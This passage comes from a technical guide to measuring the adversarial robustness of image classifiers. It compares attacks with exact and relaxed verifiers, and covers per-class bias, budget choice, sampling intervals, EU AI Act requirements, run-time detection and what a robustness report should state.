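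A tighter relaxation does not always certify more inputs in practice. In another of their examples, the linear verifier certified 14% of the inputs, the semidefinite verifier certified 22%, and the two together certified 36%. These figures imply that the two verifiers certified no inputs in common. In theory, the semidefinite verifier should have certified every input that the linear one did, but its calculation did not converge on some inputs.

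An exact verifier with unlimited time would remove the mismatch, because its answer depends only on the function the network computes. With a time limit, the mismatch reappears as images the verifier cannot resolve, such as the ten on each EDAC network. Low certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence against a network unless its training was designed for that verifier or its accuracy under attack is also low.

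### Are some classes or groups less robust?

Average robustness over a test set can hide a class that is easy to attack. This matters for fairness when the classes are groups of people, and for safety when some mistakes are worse than others. Researchers have looked for differences in robustness between classes using attacks, randomised smoothing and exact verifiers.

Dooley's (2022) thesis proposal, *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, calls a difference in robustness between groups "robustness bias" and estimates it from above with adversarial attacks and from below with smoothing. Dooley writes that some groups, such as Black people in face image datasets, may be more susceptible to attack than others across many models.

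Using two estimates is sensible, but both can rank one group as more robust when the true ranking is the reverse. Suppose that the average certified and attacked distances are 0.20 and 0.50 for group G, and 0.25 and 0.60 for group H. H is more robust by both estimates. The true averages could still be 0.45 for G and 0.30 for H, since each lies between its group's two estimates, and G would then be more robust. With smoothing, the certificate is also not a lower bound on the distances of the original network, which is the one that the attack tests.

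Attack errors can also be concentrated in one class. On the adversarially trained network of Carlini and colleagues, the attack overestimated the exact distances for one digit 9 by 27% to 89%, depending on the target digit, compared with an average of about 12% for that network. If other 9s behaved in the same way, a study based on this attack would rate the class as much more robust than it is.

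In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring distances with an exact verifier. They took 100 test images of each digit and searched for d* in steps of 0.002 on three ordinary MNIST networks. About 2% of the cases hit time or memory limits. For each pair of digits, they then tested whether the two sets of distances could plausibly come from the same distribution. Depending on the network, 33 to 38 of the 45 pairs differed significantly, where chance alone would produce about two.

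The exact distances therefore confirm the finding from attacks that classes differ in robustness. They do not support a fixed list of weak classes, because one network could be more robust than a second network on one digit and less robust on another. This is in some tension with Dooley's suggestion that the same groups are at a disadvantage across many models. Both may be right, since faces and digits are different data, and a group that is rare or badly photographed in a training set could be at a disadvantage in every model trained on that set. Nobody can verify large face-recognition networks exactly, so the evidence about groups of people still comes from attacks and smoothing.

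The distance to the nearest adversarial example also depends on the target class. For images of a 9, this distance differed significantly between many of the digits that the network could wrongly classify them as. The researchers give the example of a 130 km/h traffic sign, which is much more dangerous to misclassify as a stop sign than as a 120 km/h sign. An overall d* for that sign would not show how small a change could cause the more dangerous error.

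These comparisons leave out images that the network misclassifies before any attack, which can make a poorly recognised class look more robust than it is. One of the three networks recognised 99.7% of the 1s in the MNIST test set but only 82.9% of the 8s. A fair comparison of the two digits would count each misclassified 8 as a distance of zero.

### Conclusions that depend on one budget

Even an exact verifier can lead to the wrong conclusion if the test covers only one budget. Bosman and colleagues verified two ordinary MNIST networks (net and relu_4_1024) in both of their studies. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that were robust.

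| Images | Budget | net | relu_4_1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 training images | 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| | 0.04 | 49% | 66% |
| Up to 1,000 test images | 0.012 | 94.8% | 93.9% |
| | 0.04 | 40.4% | 71.9% |

At 0.012, a common choice in earlier papers, net is ahead, but at 0.04 it is far behind. The distances are exact to within the step size, so the reversal is not caused by an attack or a relaxation. The gap at 0.04 is far too large to be chance, but net's lead at 0.012 is only 0.9 points on the test images, about as large as the sampling error.

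The treatment of misclassified images also affects the comparison at the smaller budget. Net classified 97.5% of the 1,000 test images correctly, and relu_4_1024 classified 93.5% correctly. If every misclassified image counts as a failure, as in true robust accuracy, the figures at 0.012 become roughly 92% and 88%, and Net's lead grows from under one point to more than four. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 is still well ahead.

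Bosman and colleagues also found a pair of networks in which one was more robust at every budget, so a test at any single budget would have given the correct ranking.

Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose in *Robustness Margin* to fix the acceptable failure rate instead of the budget. Their robustness margin is the largest budget that a chosen share of the correctly classified inputs, such as 95%, can withstand. The user no longer has to choose ε, but if two networks' curves cross, their ranking can still depend on the chosen failure rate. On the training images in the table, net has the larger margin at a failure rate of 5%, because all its images withstand a budget of 0.012 and only 93% of relu_4_1024's do. At a failure rate of 50%, relu_4_1024 has the larger margin, because most images withstand 0.04 on relu_4_1024 but not on net.

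Kielhöfer and colleagues also found that they needed at least 200 images to tell reliably which of two networks had the larger margin if they assumed nothing about the distribution of distances. They needed about 100 if they assumed it was log-normal. With fewer than 20 images, the method without the assumption tended to show a difference between networks even when they were equally robust. Slightly inaccurate distances for 1,000 images may therefore be better evidence of which model is more robust than exact distances for 20.

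#### Whether the same images are weak on every network

If images ranked in the same order by distance on every network, a developer could measure distances on one network and use them to choose test images for the next. Bosman and colleagues compared the rankings across their 12 ordinary MNIST networks. The average correlation between networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Networks with similar architectures tended to have more similar rankings. The lowest correlation on test images, 0.13, was between net and relu_4_1024, the pair that changes places in the table.

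Networks from certified training agree much more closely. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified MNIST networks could be certified on each of the 10,000 test images. At a budget of 0.3, none of the six could be certified on 452 images. If the networks had failed independently, the expected number would have been zero. They suggest that some images are intrinsically difficult.

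A shared weakness of the verifier could explain at most 71 of the 452 images, because only 71 were undecided for the TAPS network at this budget. That network misclassifies at least 381 of them, either unmodified or after an attack. The six networks also share an architecture and use interval bounds in their training, which may be why they agree so much more than the 12 ordinary networks. An image that is hard for all six may still be easy for a network with a different design.

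## Choosing, combining and reporting the two

The right tool depends on what someone will do with the result, and on what happens if it is wrong.

| Purpose | Is an attack enough? | Cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Yes | A fault stays in the network until someone else finds it |
| Tracking a training run | Yes, with an occasional stronger attack | A wasted run, or a poor choice of which version to keep |
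| Comparing defences | Yes, if the lead is larger than the likely error | People adopt a defence that adds nothing |
| Claiming a level of robustness | No | Users rely on a minimum that nobody has established |
| Supporting a safety case | No | Injury or other serious harm |

A developer who wants to find faults can use an attack, which finds adversarial examples with the least computation. The developer only needs to check that each example still causes an error in the deployed program and lies within the perturbation budget and the valid input range. A verifier becomes useful once the attack stops finding examples, because it may show whether any remain.

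During training, developers compare successive versions of one network, so keeping an attack's settings fixed cancels much of its error. A short PGD run on a few hundred images is usually enough to show whether robustness is rising. But attacked accuracy also rises if the network learns to mask its gradients. To detect this, developers can run a stronger attack and a gradient-free attack on about every tenth version. Certified training also needs a fast verifier, because attacked accuracy can keep rising while certified accuracy falls, as it did in the TinyImageNet runs of Melis and colleagues.

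The calculation used earlier for EDAC and MTL-IBP applies to any comparison of two defences. Suppose the leading model is ahead by L percentage points, and the attack broke B per cent of the test inputs on it. Even if the attack missed nothing on the other model, it would have to miss at least

L / (L + B)

of the leader's vulnerable inputs to erase the lead. With B at 38%, a lead of 2 points disappears if the attack missed 5% of them, and a lead of 15 points if it missed 28%. Single PGD runs missed more than 5% on almost every small network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, so a lead of 2 points under PGD means little. Each defence also needs its own adaptive attack and the checks on attack strength described earlier.

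A claim such as "at least 50% robust accuracy" needs certificates, because attacked accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A developer without a verifier should name the attack and claim only that a given share of inputs survived it.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Attacks can be used to try to refute the argument, but they are not enough to support it. Certificates for test images are not enough either, because they do not cover new images from the camera. The argument therefore needs a proof about all the inputs the system may receive, a certificate computed for each input as it arrives, or a safeguard that still works when an attack on the network succeeds. Proofs about all inputs are realistic mainly for small networks with few input variables, such as the ACAS Xu networks.

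### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The article's text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate". It does not specify an attack, verifier, norm, budget or minimum score, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers therefore have to choose their own test and justify it as suited to the risk.

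Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers adversarial examples in its paragraph on cybersecurity. A separate paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise without an attacker, so a good result under attack is evidence about only part of what the article requires. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in these provisions and offer their analysis to inform future standards and measurement methods.

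The requirements do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The text published by the Council of the EU sets the starting date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The supporting European standards were also unfinished in mid-2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that several had been out for public consultation that spring and others were in final approval.

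Under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, a manufacturer's declaration of conformity can also satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as it covers the same requirements. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to AI systems in civil aviation and certain other sectors. According to the Council of the EU text, these sectors' own laws will "in due course" incorporate requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15. The developer of an aircraft system therefore has to look to aviation rules for the evidence required, and can use Article 15 only as a guide to what those rules will eventually contain.

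According to the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it "requires some form of formal analysis". The standard allows for a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, and a failed attack is none of these. It also cautions that a guarantee for one test sample does not extend to the others, and that formal methods can be hard to scale. It presents formal methods as a complement to other tests, so attacks can still be used alongside them.

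### The combined procedure

Running an attack and a relaxed verifier first leaves fewer inputs for the slow exact verifier:

1. Run the network on every test input and count the ones it misclassifies as failures.
2. Attack the rest, and confirm each adversarial example by running the network on it.
3. Run a fast relaxed verifier on the survivors.
4. Run an exact verifier, with a time limit, on the survivors that still have no certificate.
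5. Report whatever remains as undecided.

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images and the attack breaks another 380. The remaining 520 give an attacked accuracy of 52%. If the relaxed verifier certifies 410 of them, true robust accuracy lies between 41% and 52%, with 110 images undecided.

Suppose the exact verifier has ten minutes for each of the 110 inputs. It proves 70 robust, finds adversarial examples for 15 and runs out of time on 25. True robust accuracy is then between 48% and 50.5%. This stage takes at most about 18 hours on one machine, compared with up to 87 hours if the exact verifier had to check all 520 survivors.

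If the verifiers are sound, the order of the stages affects only the running time. Interval bounds take far less computation than a long attack, so computing them first may be faster. Attacking the certified inputs is still worthwhile, because if an input is both certified and broken, one of the tools has an error or their settings don't match.

Anyone who runs these stages with ADA's package VERONA should install the GPU version, because the default version uses only the CPU and α,β-CROWN needs a GPU to run at a practical speed.

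#### How much time a cascade saves

Maleki, Adibi and colleagues measured the benefit of running a fast linear verifier before a slow semidefinite one, using the two MNIST networks from the previous section. They also tried a faster semidefinite stage that starts with few constraints, adds more only if the proof fails, and leaves out those that hardly improve the bound. The table shows how much less time each cascade took than the semidefinite verifier alone, calculated from the published average times.

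| Budget | Grad-NN, basic cascade | Grad-NN, faster version | LP-NN, basic cascade | LP-NN, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 42% | 66% | 82% | 90% |
| 0.15 | 14% | 54% | 80% | 89% |
| 0.20 | 14% | 59% | 78% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 54% | 78% | 88% |

The saving from the basic cascade depends almost entirely on how many inputs the linear verifier certifies. If it takes time T₁ per input and certifies a share c, and the slow verifier takes T₂, the saving is

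c − T₁/T₂

Here T₁ is tiny, so the saving is c. The value of c is about 80% on LP-NN, whose training suited the linear verifier, but drops to 14% on Grad-NN once the budget exceeds 0.1.

The published times for the basic cascade match this formula to the last digit, so they were probably calculated from averages and not timed separately. The inputs that reach the slow verifier may be harder than average, in which case the real saving would be smaller.

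Adding constraints step by step can also waste time. When no constraints were left out, the stepwise cascade took 13.5% longer than the slow verifier alone on Grad-NN at a budget of 0.25. An input that fails every step has to go through all of them.

An attack would help most in the cascade, which has no attack stage. At a budget of 0.25, PGD broke 58% of the inputs on Grad-NN and the linear verifier certified 14%, so running both first would leave only 28% for the slow verifier. The time saved could then reach 72% instead of 14%, but it would probably be somewhat less, because the slow verifier stops at the first wrong class it cannot rule out and so spends less time than average on vulnerable inputs.

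A cascade certifies every input that at least one of its verifiers certifies. At a budget of 0.2 on LP-NN, the linear verifier certified 78% of the inputs, the semidefinite one 66%, and the cascade 82%. A cascade also repeats every false certificate from its verifiers, so all of them need to be sound.

### Verifying only a sample

An exact verifier that is too slow for all 520 survivors can still measure how many vulnerable images the attack missed. Draw 100 survivors at random and verify those. Suppose 2 prove breakable and 98 robust. The best estimate is that 2% of all survivors are vulnerable, but a sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. The 95% interval, calculated by the standard Clopper-Pearson method, runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Since

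true robust accuracy = attacked accuracy × (1 − vulnerable share of survivors)

true robust accuracy on this test set is between 48.3% and 51.9%. The relaxed verifier gave a range of 41% to 52%, so the sample narrows it considerably, at the price of replacing a proof with a statement at 95% confidence.

The sample must be random, because a choice such as the 100 images that are fastest to verify would probably contain too few vulnerable ones. The interval applies only to these 1,000 images. For images in general, the choice of test set adds about 3 points of uncertainty in either direction.

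Sampling works better after the relaxed verifier has run, because the 410 images it certified cannot be vulnerable. Suppose the exact verifier checks 50 of the 110 undecided images and finds 5 vulnerable. The 95% interval for the vulnerable share of the 110 is 3.3% to 21.8%, or about 4 to 24 images, which puts true robust accuracy between 49.6% and 51.6%. This range is narrower than the one from sampling without the relaxed verifier and takes half as many exact verifications, although the undecided images are likely to take longer to verify on average.

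#### Why time-outs must stay in the count

If verification had timed out on 10 of the 98 images counted as robust in the sample of 100 survivors, the sample would contain 2 vulnerable images, 88 robust ones and 10 unknown, so between 2 and 12 could be vulnerable. With 12, the upper end of the interval for the vulnerable share rises to 20.0%, and the lower end for true robust accuracy falls to about 41.6%, barely above the 41% that the relaxed verifier had already proved. The upper end for true robust accuracy stays at 51.9%.

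Leaving out the time-outs would hide this problem. With 2 vulnerable images out of 90, the lower end would be 47.9%, almost as high as if the verifier had finished every query. This calculation assumes that the unresolved images resemble the resolved ones, which is doubtful. Exact verifiers tend to be slowest when the lowest margin in the region is close to zero, and PGD tends to miss adversarial examples when d* is close to the budget. The attack may therefore be least reliable on the images that time out. If half of those 10 images were vulnerable, the vulnerable share of the sample would be 7%, whereas dropping them gives 2.2%.

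The bias can also go the other way. Proving robustness usually takes a verifier longer than finding an adversarial example, so the time-outs could be mostly robust images. Since the direction is unknown, a careful evaluator calculates the range twice, once counting all time-outs as vulnerable and once counting them all as robust. Any spare computation is best used to extend the time limit for those 10 images. The same problem affects the comparison by Marro and Lombardi, who left out the cases that their exact verifier did not solve.

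### Measuring how common harmful changes are

Some tools produce guarantees for large networks by measuring a different property. One such property is adversarial density, which *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) defines as the share of inputs in the permitted region that are adversarial examples. The paper's program, PROVERO, runs the network on random inputs from the region and reports whether the density is below a chosen threshold.

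The user also chooses a tolerance and an error rate. If the threshold and tolerance are both 0.1% and the error rate is 1%, PROVERO answers "yes" with at least 99% probability when the density is 0.1% or less, and "no" with at least 99% probability when it is above 0.2%. Between those densities, it can give either answer.

Estimating the density directly to this precision would take about 55 million samples. PROVERO usually needs far fewer because it starts with easier tests, such as whether the density is far above or far below the threshold, and tests values closer to the threshold only if the result is unclear. In one example, with a threshold of 10% and a true density of 30%, it needs 4,246 samples.

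Baluta and colleagues ran PROVERO on five ImageNet networks with roughly 15 to 50 million hidden units. It returned a definite answer within 2,000 seconds for more than 98% of the queries, while the verifier ERAN timed out on all five networks.

Density is the right measure when the changes are random, as with sensor noise. It also helps in choosing a network for randomised smoothing, which depends on how often noisy copies get the wrong answer. Against an attacker, a low density provides little assurance. Take a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and suppose that the margin is linear, with weights of equal size on all of them, and that no value is near the edge of the valid range. If d* is half the L∞ budget, a single gradient step finds an adversarial example. Random changes to so many values mostly cancel out, however, and a standard inequality for sums of random numbers (Hoeffding's)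 puts the density at no more than

e^(−3072/8) ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁷

PROVERO would almost certainly report, correctly, that the density is below the threshold, even though an attacker could fool the network with half the permitted change.

The program can also search for the largest budget that keeps the density below 0.1%. Its developers call this budget the adversarial hardness. Across 38 networks, with 25 images each, the average correlation between hardness and the distance found by PGD was 0.86, but it was only 0.58 on the ImageNet network Inception-v3. The developers suggest using hardness alongside attacks to compare models, and caution that it is not the distance to the nearest adversarial example. In the linear example, the hardness would be about 31 times d*. A measure can therefore rank images in nearly the right order and still be far too large to use as a safe distance.

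### Using an attack at run time

A robustness figure measured on a test set gives no guarantee for the next input. Marro and Lombardi propose Counter-Attack, which attacks each input as it arrives. If the attack finds a change within ε that alters the network's answer, the system flags the input and either rejects it or passes it to something slower and more robust, such as a person.

The scheme detects every adversarial change within ε without needing the original input. Suppose someone changes x into x′, at a distance of at most ε, and the network's answer changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and gets a different answer, so an exact attack starting from x′ is certain to find x or another such input, and the scheme flags x′.

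An attacker who can make changes larger than ε has to find an input that the network gets wrong and that is robust within ε. Marro and Lombardi prove that, in the worst case, this problem belongs to a class that complexity theorists believe is harder than the class for finding an ordinary adversarial example. They expect the problem to be easy in practice if the attacker's budget is much larger than ε.

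With an inexact attack, a flag is still reliable, because the attack has found a nearby input with a different answer. But unflagged inputs no longer have a guarantee. The attacker only needs an adversarial input from which the defender's attack fails, and can look for one by running a copy of that attack in advance. PGD never moves from its starting point on the version of the one-input network that rounds its inputs, so the scheme would flag nothing there.

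Miss rates measured on clean test images don't reliably show how well the scheme works, because at run time the attack starts from the altered input. On the one-input network without rounding, PGD from x = 0 misses the adversarial example at −1. But if someone submits −1, PGD follows the slope back past −0.88, where the network's answer changes, and the scheme flags the input. A proper test would therefore start the run-time attack from adversarial inputs, including ones an attacker has chosen to defeat the scheme.

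Replacing the attack with a relaxed verifier restores the guarantee if the system accepts only inputs that the verifier certifies, but the system would then also flag many robust inputs. It could run an attack first to flag some inputs quickly and then try to certify the rest, but it would still have to flag any that the verifier couldn't certify. A certified answer may also be wrong, because a certificate shows only that the answer is stable.

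The scheme also flags unaltered inputs on which the network is not robust. In the worked example, the attack succeeded on 380 of 1,000 unaltered images, so a system using that attack would flag at least 38% of unaltered inputs. Marro and Lombardi therefore see the scheme as a complement to robust training.

### What a report must state

An adequate summary of the worked example, before any exact verification, would be: "Of 1,000 test images, the network classified 900 correctly. The attack broke 380 of these, the verifier certified 410, and 110 are undecided. True robust accuracy is between 41% and 52%." Readers also need the following details to judge or repeat the result:

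- **Network:** the exact version, with any preprocessing or randomness, and the number format, library, hardware and batch size used in testing and in deployment.
- **Inputs:** how many there were, how the testers chose them, and whether they removed any, such as misclassified images or ones that an earlier attack had broken.
- **Permitted changes:** the norm, the budget, the valid range and the reason for choosing that budget. Results at several budgets, or a distribution of distances, are better than a single figure.
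- **Attack:** the implementation and version, loss, step rule, number of steps and restarts, and any adaptation to the defence, including attempts that failed.
- **Attack strength:** the results of the checks, including how often the attack found planted adversarial examples and how often random guessing did.
- **Verifier:** the version, settings, time limit and hardware, whether it is sound, how it treats rounding, and its record on instances with known answers.
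- **Unresolved inputs:** separate counts of time-outs, crashes and answers of "unknown", with none of them left out of the total.
- **Sampling:** how the testers drew the sample, its size, the method used for the interval, and the range with all unresolved inputs counted first as vulnerable and then as robust.
- **Kind of guarantee:** whether the result is a proof, a certificate that holds with a stated probability, an estimate of density, or only the failure of an attack. For randomised smoothing, the report must also make clear that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier.
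- **Results for each input:** the adversarial examples, certified radii and undecided cases, so that others can try a stronger attack or a better verifier on the same inputs.
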